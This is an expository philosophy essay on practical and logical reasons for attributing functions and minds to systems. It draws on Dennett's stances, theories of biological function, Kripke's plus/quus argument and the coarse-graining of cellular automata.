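# Practical and logical reasons for attributing functions and minds to complex systems

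## Two reasons for saying that a system has a purpose or a mind

People describe many things by what they are for, or by what they believe and want, and philosophers of mind ask what justifies these descriptions. Two everyday cases suggest that the answer is not always the same. A doctor says that the heart is for pumping blood. The heart is also an enormous collection of molecules, but no doctor can work with it at that level, so doctors describe it by its job. A woman who asks a friend the time assumes that he may know it, that he will understand her question, and that he will mean what he says in reply. The complexity of his brain has no obvious bearing on these assumptions. It is hard to see how she could be asking him anything without them.

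The doctor has a practical reason for going beyond physics. Many philosophers hold that the woman has a different kind of reason, which they call logical. To state either reason exactly, we need terms for the different ways of describing a thing.

### Physical, functional and intentional description

The most widely used vocabulary comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explained them again, using an alarm clock as an example.

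Taking the physical stance means using the laws of nature to predict what a thing will do from what it consists of, what state it is in and what is acting on it. A cook takes this stance when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The method works for everything in principle (Dennett calls this a dogma of the physical sciences), but the calculation is often far too difficult for anyone to do. An account of this kind is a physical description.

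Hardly anyone uses physics to predict when an alarm clock will ring. People can tell by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, or whether it has brass wheels or silicon chips inside. They assume that the clock is meant to ring at the time shown and that it is in working order. This is called the design stance. A clockmaker can take the same stance in more detail, by thinking about what each gear does without caring which metal it is made of. But these predictions are reliable only while the clock works. If someone pumps it full of liquid helium, knowing what the parts are for no longer helps, and one has to go back to physics.

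Dennett also applies the design stance to hearts, kidneys and the stamens of flowers, which come from natural selection rather than an engineer. "Functional description" is therefore a less misleading name for what the stance produces. Such a description explains what a system or its parts are for, and allows for malfunction.

The intentional stance takes more steps. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett's starting rule is to assume that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as that somebody lied to the agent. We also assume perfect rationality at first, then lower that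 estimate when the agent's behaviour falls short of it.

An intentional description treats a system as having beliefs, desires and intentions, and as acting on them more or less reasonably. In Dennett's 1971 example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict that the mouse will go toward the cheese, even without knowing about maze experiments, by assuming that it has noticed both the cat and the cheese, wants food and wants to avoid the cat.

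We can take any of the three stances toward the same object, so they don't divide objects into three kinds. A chess computer's opponent may treat it as an agent, an engineer redesigning it may treat it as a set of working parts, and a technician repairing it may treat it as physical hardware. A person can switch between these views without contradiction.

### What "intentional" means here

In ordinary English "intentional" means "on purpose", but in philosophy intentionality is the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things, and traces the word to the Latin *tendere*, with the image of the mind as a bow that can be aimed at different targets. The belief that it rained yesterday has intentionality because it is about the weather, though nobody does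 anything on purpose merely by having it. Intending to do something is only one of many states with intentionality, along with hoping, fearing, loving and remembering. In 1971 Dennett capitalized "Intentional" to distinguish the philosophical sense from the ordinary one.

The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. He held that every mental phenomenon has it and that no physical phenomenon has anything like it. One of his reasons for thinking it peculiar is that a mental state can be about something that doesn't exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can admire Sherlock Holmes as well as Albert Einstein.

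Philosophers still argue over whether Brentano was right that nothing physical could be about anything, but a weaker point is enough to raise the problem of attribution. A list of the position and state of every molecule in the friend's brain would not include the entry "thinks it is ten past four", and a similar list for the heart would not include the fact that pumping is its job. Such facts may follow from the lists in some way. Still, anyone who asserts them is saying something that is not written there, and it is fair to ask for the reason.

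### The practical reason

The practical reason for attributing a function or a mind to a system is that no other description we can use serves our purpose.

This reason concerns only explanations "that we can use", so it does not assume that physics cannot explain the behaviour. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asks why we should not always prefer chemical explanations of behaviour, since they are more general and more precise. One possible answer, which is the practical reason in its plainest form, is that we often do not know the chemical explanation and use the intentional one for want of anything better. Another is that thoughts explain some human movements that chemistry cannot, but Bennett remarks that nobody believes this any more.

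In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979), a computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, says it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. McCarthy writes that ascribing mental qualities is "perhaps never logically required even for humans", but that we may have to do it to state reasonably briefly what we know about a machine's condition at a given moment.

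McCarthy had drawn the contrast more bluntly in the 1976 draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, where he wrote that "a practical theory" of how machines or humans behave might require mental qualities. In the published version he lists six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a computer program even when one has its complete text. One is that simulating the program together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. Another is that beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the code. He calls all six "epistemological", meaning that they come from limits on what we can find out, calculate and generalise.

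A practical necessity of this sort is always conditional. Dennett writes that a physical system can be so complex, and yet so organised, that treating it as if it had beliefs and desires becomes "pragmatically necessary for prediction". He also says that one can always refuse to do so. Refusing has a disadvantage, such as losing the game to a chess computer, but anyone willing to accept that disadvantage has made no mistake. The necessity also ends if someone finds a better description that people can use.

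To give us a practical reason for making it, the attribution must also do something for us that the simpler descriptions available could not. A true prediction is not enough. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and one would then correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew that it would not move, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit. Similarly, saying that an alarm clock "wants" to wake its owner at seven adds nothing to what one can read off the dial.

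Philosophers disagree about how much follows when the practical reason applies. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?*, discuss Dennett's 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that talk of beliefs is "practically indispensable" even though, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs. In *True Believers*, by contrast, Dennett insists that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon. The practical reason as stated is compatible with either view, because it explains why we talk of beliefs but leaves open whether there are any.

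### The logical reason

The logical reason for attributing a mind to a system is that refusing to do so would make our own acts, such as asserting or asking, unintelligible.

The logical reason applies only to interlocutors, those we talk with and whose utterances we take as saying something that may be true, false or worth answering. It is therefore narrower than the practical reason. It can justify attributing minds but not functions, since we can talk with something without attributing a function to it. It also doesn't depend on the interlocutor being complex or on our being able to predict what he will say. The woman who asks her friend the time may have no idea what he will answer. But if the philosophers who give this reason are right, she cannot put her question to him as a question while holding that he neither understands nor means anything.

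"Logical" is a slightly awkward word for this kind of reason, because denying the attribution is not a formal contradiction. "My friend has no beliefs" is a consistent sentence, and it would be true of a waxwork mistaken for the friend. But if a woman asks her friend the time, accepts "ten past four" as his answer, and still maintains that he has no beliefs, her claim conflicts with what she is doing. Similarly, if someone says "I promise to come, but I am not committing myself to anything", we can easily imagine a person who is not committed to coming, but we cannot make sense of the speaker as promising.

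This matters for how to read McCarthy's remark, which is probably compatible with there being a logical reason, although it looks at first like a flat denial. McCarthy does not say what he means by "logically required", but he is discussing the description of a system at that point. He probably means that one could describe a human being completely without mental terms and without contradiction. Someone who believes in the logical reason can agree, because her claim is about the person giving the description, who at some point will want to tell somebody about it.

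### The pull to see minds

People also attribute minds when they have neither reason. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, and it is very easily triggered. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* collects studies in which people ascribed goals and intentions to robots, animals, gods and animated shapes, a line of research that goes back to Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. According to an influential theory by Nicholas Epley and colleagues, the tendency depends on how readily a thing brings human beings to mind, on the wish for company, and on the need to understand and predict one's surroundings. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which applies the theory to robots, uses the technical term "effectance" for this last motive.

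Effectance, the desire to understand and predict one's surroundings, is different from the practical reason for attributing minds. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes an experiment by Adam Waytz, Carey Morewedge and colleagues, whose participants read about gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably. The participants anthropomorphised the unpredictable gadgets significantly more. So people attribute minds to things when other ways of predicting them fail, which is also when there might be a practical reason to do so. But the finding only explains why people make the attribution, not whether it helps them.

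The same article reports that once people have anthropomorphised a thing, they also see it as more predictable, but that does not mean they can predict it. Dennett gives the example of astrology, a popular strategy for predicting what people will do, whose forecasts come true only by luck or because they are too vague to fail. People still use it because they want to know the future. But however natural it feels to call the gadget stubborn, there is a practical reason to do so only if treating it as stubborn helps someone use or mend it.

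The logical reason does not depend on the pull either. A man on the telephone to a tedious official may have no sense of a warm human presence at the other end, but he still has to take the official to be telling him something. Someone who watches a triangle chase a circle across a screen may feel strongly that the triangle is angry, yet nothing he says or asks would stop making sense if he dropped the idea.

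### Two necessities or one?

The blog post *Intentionality, Function and Description* (2012) distinguishes practical from logical reasons for attributing functions or intentionality to a system. It starts from the view that we must attribute intentionality to an interlocutor, and may attribute it to other things if doing so works. It then proposes an intermediate group of systems, to which we "must practically, as opposed to 'logically'" attribute functions or intentionality because lower-level descriptions, such as those in terms of molecules, are "just too complex". Its examples are the higher-level systems of biology, some computer systems and perhaps brains. The post treats these practical grounds as different from the grounds for attributing a mind to an interlocutor, but leaves open whether the two are related in some way that the distinction misses.

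It is unclear whether the need to credit an interlocutor with a mind is a special case of the practical need for such attributions, or would remain even if nothing were too complex for us. A being with unlimited knowledge and computing power could predict anything without attributing functions or beliefs, but it is not obvious that it could ask somebody a question without attributing beliefs to them. This suggests that the two needs are separate. But both apply only to a person who is engaged in something, such as mending a machine or having a conversation. Dennett calls the intentional stance unavoidable towards oneself and one's fellow intelligent beings, but adds that this is relative to one's interests. For instance, we need the stance towards other people if we intend to learn what they know. Talking then seems to be one more purpose that no other description serves.

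## How attributing a law, a function and an intention differ

Suppose someone types 68 + 57 into a pocket calculator and the display shows 5 instead of 125. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on how we describe the calculator.

An engineer who takes the physical stance might find a corroded contact. The current flowed as it always does in a circuit with such a contact, and the display lit up accordingly. If the current had flowed differently, she would have to conclude that she had missed something about the circuit or had the laws of electricity wrong. She could not conclude that the current had broken a law of nature. Nothing can, because a real exception would show that the supposed law was not a law.

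A system can have a function that it fails to perform. A calculator that fails to add has malfunctioned, but its function is still to add, which is why its owner can reasonably complain about it.

An intentional description allows for failures other than malfunction. A man who reads a misprinted timetable may believe that his train leaves at nine when it leaves at eight. His belief is false even though his eyes and brain work properly. It would also be unreasonable if he kept trusting the timetable after watching the train leave. Whereas we judge a part by its function, we judge a belief by whether it is true and whether it fits what else the believer has reason to think.

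Saying that the calculator believes 68 + 57 is 5 adds little, because it has no other beliefs that this one could conflict with, such as the belief that the sum of two positive numbers is larger than either.

Philosophers disagree about how to classify the calculator's failure. Tucker (2018) treats miscomputation as a special kind of malfunction. On this view, a device with a broken battery may fail to compute what it should, but it does not miscompute. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, recognises only hardware problems and programming errors. To apply either description, we must already know what the calculator should have done.

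### What makes something a function

An account of function has to separate a thing's functions from its accidental effects and allow for malfunction. Noses help us breathe and also hold up glasses, but *The Strangeness of Functions* treats holding up glasses as a lucky side effect. A stomach that has shut down after a drug overdose still has the function of digesting food, even though it can't do so.

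Two older proposals show why it is hard to define a function. Carl Hempel suggested in 1959 that the heartbeat's function is to circulate blood, not to make heart sounds, because circulation keeps the organism in proper working order. But Cummins objects in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that being in working order just means being able to perform one's functions. Replacing "working order" with "health" does not help, since some salmon die from using their sex organs. Ernest Nagel proposed in 1961 that a part's function is something the system could not do without that part, but then a left kidney would have no function in anyone with a healthy right one.

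Larry Wright (1973) instead defined a part's function by why the part is there. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump, so their function is to pump. This also covers tools, which are there because somebody wanted what they do.

Christopher Boorse (1976) gave a well-known counterexample to Wright's formula. A scientist notices chlorine leaking from a hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, and he is unconscious as a result of the leak. Wright's formula therefore implies, implausibly, that the leak's function is to knock out the scientist.

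Ruth Millikan (1984) avoids this result by limiting functions to things that belong to a line of copies. Godfrey-Smith summarises her view roughly as saying that a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that explains, through selection, why the present ones exist. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no function. The stomach that has shut down keeps its function, because it descends from stomachs that digested food. Millikan's account is less general than Wright's and needs an addition to cover newly invented tools, which have no ancestors.

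Selection can also favour things that seem to have no function. Buller describes the segregation distorter, a gene that disrupts sperm production. In males with one copy, it ends up in 95–99% of the functional sperm, while males with two copies are sterile or die before they can reproduce. Disrupting sperm production explains why the gene survives, but biologists do not call this its function. To exclude such cases, Godfrey-Smith counts a part's effect as a function only if it benefited the larger system containing the part.

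Another objection is that William Harvey announced the function of the heart in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin, so he cannot have meant anything about natural selection. Millikan can accept this because her theory is about what functions are, much as a chemist might offer a theory of what water is to people who have always used the word.

Cummins rejects the assumption that a function explains why a part is there. His example is the contractile vacuole, which pumps excess water out of single-celled freshwater organisms. Some marine species have one too, although they risk losing too much water. Cummins concludes that organisms have the vacuole because their genes specify it, regardless of what it does for them. Selection can remove a bad genetic plan but cannot rewrite it. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues instead that functions can help explain why a structure is present,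 even in evolved systems. This seems right for whole populations, since today's organisms inherit their plans partly because organisms with other plans died out.

On Cummins's own account, functions explain what the containing system can do. A part has the function of doing something, relative to a particular analysis of the system, if two conditions hold:

- the part is capable of doing it in that system;
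- the analysis adequately explains some capacity of the whole partly by appealing to that capability.

Cummins's model is an assembly line, which can produce a car because each worker can do one task and the tasks follow in a certain order. A worker's function is the task mentioned in that explanation. Similarly, the heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. On this account, a part's function does not depend on its history or on whether it aids survival. Cummins points out that if flying became useless or even harmful to pigeons, we would still say that their wings are for flying.

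This account might still make heart sounds a function of the heart, because the circulatory system can make a throbbing noise at various speeds and the heart's beating explains this capacity. Cummins replies that such an analysis is of little interest because the parts do much the same sort of thing as the whole. An analysis is worth more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that more of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. He accepts that it is therefore a matter of degree how appropriate it is to speak of functions.

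Malfunction is harder for him to explain. A stomach that has shut down cannot digest, so on a strict reading it has lost its function. We could limit the analysis to normal stomachs, but then we need a way to tell which stomachs are normal without relying on what stomachs are for.

John Searle (1995) holds that functions are relative to observers. As *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara et al., 2010) explains his view, functions are capacities that people assign to parts in light of their own values or purposes. With organisms, the purpose is typically survival and reproduction. This makes malfunction easy to understand, since a part malfunctions when it does not do what we assigned to it. Harvey seems to have discovered the function of the heart, not assigned it, but Searle answers that Harvey discovered what the heart causes, and that we count circulation as its function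 because we value life. If we valued thumping noises above all, we would say that the heart's function was to make them.

Wright and Millikan hold that complexity alone cannot justify attributing a function, because a function depends on why the part is there. Hurricanes are very hard to predict, but they do not descend from earlier hurricanes by copying and selection, so Millikan would not attribute functions to their parts. Searle also thinks complexity is not enough, because a function requires someone to supply a purpose. Even a stone can be a doorstop if someone gives it that purpose.

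Cummins comes closest to basing the attribution of functions on complexity, but he means complexity of organisation. A heap of sand contains more grains than anyone could track, yet it has no interesting capacity that we could explain by assigning different roles to the grains. His account therefore suits the practical reason for attributing functions better than the others do, but it is also the least able to explain malfunction.

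### Whether a function needs a designer

Dennett argues that a designer's intentions do not settle what a thing is for, since people can use an old flat iron as a doorstop or anchor a boat with a large computer. His design stance therefore seems to need no designer, but Vermaas and colleagues point out that he often refers to designers. For example, he writes about the reasons of "Mother Nature" and describes reverse engineering as working out the original engineers' reasons.

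They conclude that Dennett treats two different stances as one. A person who takes what they call the teleological design stance assigns functions in light of his own purposes, without supposing that anyone else assigned them. A person who takes the intentional designer stance assumes that another rational agent assigned the functions, so he must also take the intentional stance toward that agent.

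Engineers attribute functions both with and without reference to anyone's intentions. If investigators find that a spark from an electrical switch set off a gas explosion, they may say that the switch functioned as a detonator, even if they don't think anybody installed it for that purpose. In ordinary design work, engineers describe a buzzer by what its designers and users want from it.

In archaeology, the choice of stance can change how we interpret an object. Some Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and could have worked as electric cells. If we ask only what the vessels would be good for, we may conclude that they were batteries. A rival hypothesis is that they held sacred scrolls, and that their makers believed the metals would protect the scrolls from divine terror. Stating this hypothesis requires attributing beliefs to the makers.

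Jerry Fodor and Matthew Ratcliffe think every functional description presupposes a designer with intentions, because the notion of design does. Vermaas and colleagues think this is true of the intentional designer stance but not of the teleological one. Millikan sees a dependence in the opposite direction. She thinks the intentional stance needs support from facts about design, because if a creature had come to behave rationally by pure accident, we would be foolish to expect it to continue.

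Vermaas and colleagues concede that their distinction between the stances does not resolve a dilemma about malfunction. Lynne Rudder Baker argues that malfunction in an artefact depends on what its designers or users intended. If malfunction in organisms also depends on intentions, this conflicts with Dennett's view that natural selection produced their design without any. If it does not, "malfunction" means something different for hearts and for calculators.

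### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke argued that we cannot work out a machine's function from its behaviour and circuits alone. He made the argument in a long footnote to his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, which is mainly about what makes it true that a person means one thing rather than another by a word. He developed the argument in lectures in 1984, and Burgess (2016) reconstructs it from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Its target is functionalism, the view that mental states are functional states, in one version like the states of a program running on the brain.

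The argument is easiest to follow with an invented operation that Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same results for small numbers. Both give 22 for 12 and 10, and 112 for 56 and 56. But 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5.

Suppose that nobody has ever typed a number as large as 57 into the calculator. All its past answers then fit both addition and "quaddition", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When the calculator shows 5 for 68 and 57, we can describe it as an adding machine that has malfunctioned, or as a quadding machine that is working correctly and would have malfunctioned if it had shown 125.

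With more testing, we would soon know whether the calculator keeps giving 5 for large numbers, but we could not rule out every operation of this sort. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the same results as multiplication for numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. However large the numbers we test, the limit could be higher still. Real calculators have limits too. A reader commenting on Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) mentions a pocket calculator that shows "Error" when a result is too large. We could say that it fails to add beyond that limit, or that it correctly performs an operation that resembles addition up to the limit and gives "Error" beyond it.

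Several of Feser's readers object that an engineer could open the calculator and find any part that compared each number with 57. If there were no such part, she could predict that the calculator would go on giving ordinary sums. This shows that we can know what the calculator will do, but Kripke is asking what it *should* do. A part that makes the display show 5 might be a working component of a quadding machine or a defect in an adding machine. If the part is absent, the calculator might be a sound adding machine or a quadding machine with a piece missing. As Feser puts it, even a machine with a stuck gear is doing exactly what it should, relative to a sufficiently eccentric program.

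The circuits also do not determine how to read the signals. Another of Feser's readers imagines a device that takes in 0101 and 1010 and puts out 1111, where 0 stands for high voltage and 1 for low. In binary, this could be 5 + 10 = 15. If 1 stands for high voltage instead, the same device, physically unchanged, takes in 10 and 5 and puts out 0, so it no longer appears to be adding.

Kripke argues that we cannot define the calculator's function as whatever it would do if it did not malfunction, because whether it is malfunctioning depends on which program we take it to be running. Burgess regards this as the crucial point of the whole discussion. "Malfunctioning as an adding machine" and "malfunctioning as a quadding machine" may well both describe physical conditions, and the calculator with the corroded contact is in the first but not the second. To say that it is malfunctioning, without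 saying as what, we must already have decided that it is an adding machine.

We can find out whether a real calculator adds or quadds by asking the manufacturer, but only because we attribute intentions to the people who made it. This would not work for a machine that fell from the sky, and few functionalists want to say that somebody designed the brain. Natural selection may not help either. Feser reports an argument by Jeff Buechner that for any program selection might have given us, there is another with equal survival value. If our ancestors never had to add large numbers, quadding would have served them just as well. This is also a problem for Millikan if she wants history to determine which of two such similar functions something has.

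Edward Stabler, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), disagrees with Kripke and argues that the standard account of physical computation can avoid the circle. One way to try is to describe the machine's normal conditions in purely physical terms, such as a charged battery and clean contacts, and then see which operation it performs under them. A follower of Kripke will ask why clean contacts belong on the list. Burgess also considers a reply based on the work of David Lewis, according to which addition marks a real division in nature and quaddition does not, so a machine whose behavior fits both is adding. Burgess can respond to this only with disbelief, but it would at least explain why almost no one takes quus seriously.

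Even if one of these replies succeeds, Kripke's argument affects functional attributions that we make because they work. Suppose an engineer finds an unlabelled device and predicts its displays correctly for a year by treating it as an adding machine. This gives her a good practical reason to call it one. If it then shows 5 for 68 and 57, she may keep her description and look for a fault, or she may decide that the device was never an adding machine. She will probably keep the description if cleaning a corroded contact restores the usual sums, and change it if she finds a hundred identical devices that all give 5 whenever a number reaches 57.

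The engineer's year of success did not guarantee that she would never have to change the function she attributed to the device. Laws are also open to revision, since any amount of evidence fits more than one generalisation. But when an experiment contradicts a supposed law, a physicist cannot keep the law by saying that nature malfunctioned. The engineer can say that the device malfunctioned, so a single wrong answer does not force her to give up the function, and her decision depends partly on which description is more useful. Millikan would say that the device's history fixed its function all along. If so, the engineer may be correcting a mistake when she changes her mind, but her attribution was still just as open to revision.

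### Laws and ideal conditions

One might object that treating a system as bound by laws may not be so different from treating it as having a function, since in both cases we say how it behaves under ideal conditions and set exceptions aside. The engineer excuses her device because of a corroded contact, and the physicist seems to make a similar allowance for a feather. According to the law of free fall, all bodies near the ground fall with the same acceleration. A feather falling through air does not, but nobody gives up the law, because it holds only where there is no air.

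In *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Maraguat (2010) argues that all descriptions are functional, including those of physics and chemistry. When we call something oxidation, we pick out a pattern that would be the same even if many of the atomic details were different. Maraguat also notes that Dennett's own example of a prediction from the physical stance is about an overheated pot of broth, though physics has no category for pots or broth. On this view, even describing something physically means sorting it into a functional type and presuming a kind of design.

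Cummins's theory gives some support to the comparison. He holds that attributing a function to a thing partly means attributing a disposition to it, and that a disposition is a lawlike regularity in the thing's behavior. If the function of hearts is to pump, there must be conditions under which they pump.

But the comparison does not extend to malfunction. A feather that drifts to the ground has not failed at anything, and a physicist can explain its whole descent with the laws of gravity and air resistance, without mentioning a fault. Cummins gives the example of objects that rise in water of their own accord. Archimedes' principle explains why they rise, and also why one sinks if we tie a stone to it. Burgess recalls the old idea that heavy things fall because they are trying to get where they are supposed to be. On that view, a stone stuck on a ledge might count as having failed. Physicists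 stopped describing falling bodies in terms of purposes in the seventeenth century.

The ideal conditions also differ in kind. "No air" is a physical condition that we can state without mentioning how bodies ought to fall, but it is much harder to state the ideal conditions for adding without mentioning addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains this difficulty in the case of a person. We might say that she means addition by "plus" because she would give the right sum for any two numbers, however large, if her brain had enough extra matter and she lived long enough. But nobody knows what she would do with such a brain, and she might go insane. We might say instead that she would give the right sum if she could carry out her intentions, but then we have assumed that she intends to add.

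Maraguat is right that physical descriptions leave out detail and group different arrangements of atoms together, but this does not give them a standard that things can fail to meet. For example, an iron nail that does not rust in dry air is not malfunctioning.

The comparison works better with some generalisations outside physics, such as that thirsty people drink when they have water in front of them, other things being equal. The other things include not suspecting poison and not fasting, and it is hard to see how anyone could list them all in physical terms. We may well call someone unreasonable if he is thirsty, has clean water and has no reason to refuse it, but still does not drink. He has broken no law of nature, though, and none of his organs need have malfunctioned.

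## What "too complex" means and what follows from it

We predict that a thirsty man will drink without examining a single one of his brain cells. If someone asks why we mention what he wants and not what his cells are doing, the usual answer is that the cells are too complex. This is only part of a reason. To show that we must attribute a desire to him, the argument from complexity needs four premises:

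1. We want to predict, explain or repair a system.
2. We cannot obtain a lower-level description of it (in terms of cells or molecules, for example), or cannot use one in the time we have.
3. A functional or intentional description of the system is usable and reliable enough.
4. No other description that we can use does as well.

It follows that, given what we want, we have to use the functional or intentional description.

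The blog post that separated practical from logical reasons mentions only that lower-level descriptions are "just too complex". In 1971, Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when we not only doubt that we can predict a system from its physics or its design, but also have reason to assume that it is well designed for its goals. If it is, what it ought to do is a good guide to what it will do, which makes an intentional description reliable.

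But Dennett compares the intentional stance only with the physical and design stances. If neither of those is practical and the intentional stance works, it is the only one of the three left. The fourth premise still needs a defence, because it is easy to overlook other ways of predicting things. Some physical descriptions are too coarse to mention molecules, and some predictions rest only on statistics about past behaviour.

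### Why a lower-level description may be out of reach

There are at least four obstacles to using a lower-level description, and they have different remedies.

We may not know the system's starting state. *Prediction* (2010) puts the number of molecules in an office room at about 10^25, and no instrument could record where each one is and how fast it is moving.

Small errors may grow. If two molecules meet slightly off the expected line, they leave at different angles than expected, and the next collision enlarges the difference. According to *Prediction*, nobody could predict a molecule's path beyond a few collisions. Measuring ten times more accurately keeps the prediction accurate for only a short time longer.

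Even if the starting state is known perfectly, the calculation may take too long. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes two days to compute. McCarthy gives the example of a program that would take a billion times too long to simulate.

Finally, the answer may be too long for a person to grasp. Suppose a machine printed a list of where every molecule in the room will be one second from now. At one entry per second, reading the list would take us more than 10^17 years. It would be more useful to ask the machine whether the room will be warm, but "warm" does not apply to single molecules.

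The practical reason lasts only as long as the obstacle behind it. Faster computers make the calculations quicker, which is why some scientists hope to simulate whole cells and brains, but they don't make the answer any shorter. A surgeon with a perfect molecular simulation of a heart would still want to know which valve was leaking.

### Processes with no shortcut

Some long calculations have shortcuts. To find the day of the week a million days from now, we can divide a million by seven instead of counting through the days. The remainder is one, so it will be the same day of the week as tomorrow.

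The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many natural processes allow no such shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes as much computing as working through all million steps. If he is right, one might conclude that physicists should stop looking for predictive laws of complex systems and simply run simulations.

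The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that this conclusion assumes we want to predict every detail, which we rarely do. They tested their argument on cellular automata, which are simple enough to examine exhaustively.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a new colour to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some rules soon produce a uniform or repeating pattern. Others keep producing patterns that look random or very intricate, and Wolfram conjectured that most of these are irreducible.

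Automata are useful here because we know the starting row exactly and the calculation involves no rounding. Any difficulty in predicting them must come from the amount of calculation required or the length of the answer.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarser descriptions, a procedure that physicists call coarse-graining. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a way of summarising each block as a single coarse cell. They then looked for a coarse rule that would predict the summaries without using the details. In symbols, for any three neighbouring blocks x1, x2 and x3:

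P(F(x1, x2, x3)) = G(P(x1), P(x2), P(x3))

P is the summary, F gives the state of the middle block after N steps of the original rule, and G is one step of the coarse rule. Running the original rule and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld required this to hold for every starting pattern, so a successful coarse rule is exact.

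One of their successes was rule 146, which produces a seemingly random pattern. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and has exactly one black neighbour. Otherwise it becomes white. They used blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black.

In this example, 1 is black and 0 is white. The three starting blocks are 110, 111 and 111, which we summarise as white, black, black. The outer cells drop out at each step because their new colours depend on cells beyond the edge.

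```
start          1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1
after 1 step     0 0 0 1 1 1 1
after 2 steps      0 1 0 1 1
after 3 steps        0 0 0
```

The middle block has become 000, which counts as white. We could have predicted this from the summaries alone with rule 128, which makes a cell black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now.

This always works. Under rule 146, three neighbouring cells are all black only if those three and the cell on either side of them were all black one step earlier. So a block is all black only if all nine cells in that block and its two neighbours were black three steps earlier, which is exactly what rule 128 requires of the summaries.

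Rule 128 is easy to predict. A stretch of black cells loses one cell at each end per step, so a stretch of 100 coarse cells disappears after 50 coarse steps, or 150 steps of rule 146. Rule 128 is therefore a shortcut for predicting the coarse behavior of rule 146, which looks random in detail.

The coarse description also avoids the problem of small errors growing. In a longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld made a small change to a starting row of rule 146, and the effects spread without limit. But the altered block still counted as white, so the coarse prediction stayed the same. Rule 128 predicts only how long solid black stretches last, however, so finding the finer pattern still requires running rule 146.

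Israeli and Goldenfeld found a way to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The sixteen they could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them that swap left and right or black and white. Rule 154 behaves fairly simply, so how complicated a rule looks is not a reliable guide to whether it will resist coarse-graining.

These results show less about irreducible processes than we might expect from the number 240. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, because it can carry out any computation that a computer can, but its predictable coarse version is trivial. The pattern 01010 can occur only in the starting row, so if we count blocks with that pattern as black and all others as white, we can predict correctly that every later block will be white. The 2006 paper has a better example, a fourteen-colour automaton that can also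 carry out any computation. With one way of filling in the unspecified parts of its rule, it has a coarse version that tracks three kinds of lasting structure.

The method determines whether a search for coarse rules takes too long. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every black-and-white summary for blocks of up to four cells, but the number of summaries grows as 2^(2^N), where N is the block size. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, calculated that the same approach would take about 10^27 years for blocks of seven, even at a thousandth of a second per step. They completed the search on an ordinary laptop by abandoning each partly specified summary as soon as it broke the condition. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the sixteen rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had failed to coarse-grain.

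*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and says that irreducibility "reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables". This seems too strong, because no choice of variables gives a shortcut to the exact state of rule 110 after a million steps. Coarse-graining replaces that question with a different one that we may be equally happy to have answered. Israeli and Goldenfeld say that the choice of a coarse description depends partly on us and partly on the system. The rule determines which summaries work, and we choose among them according to what interests us.

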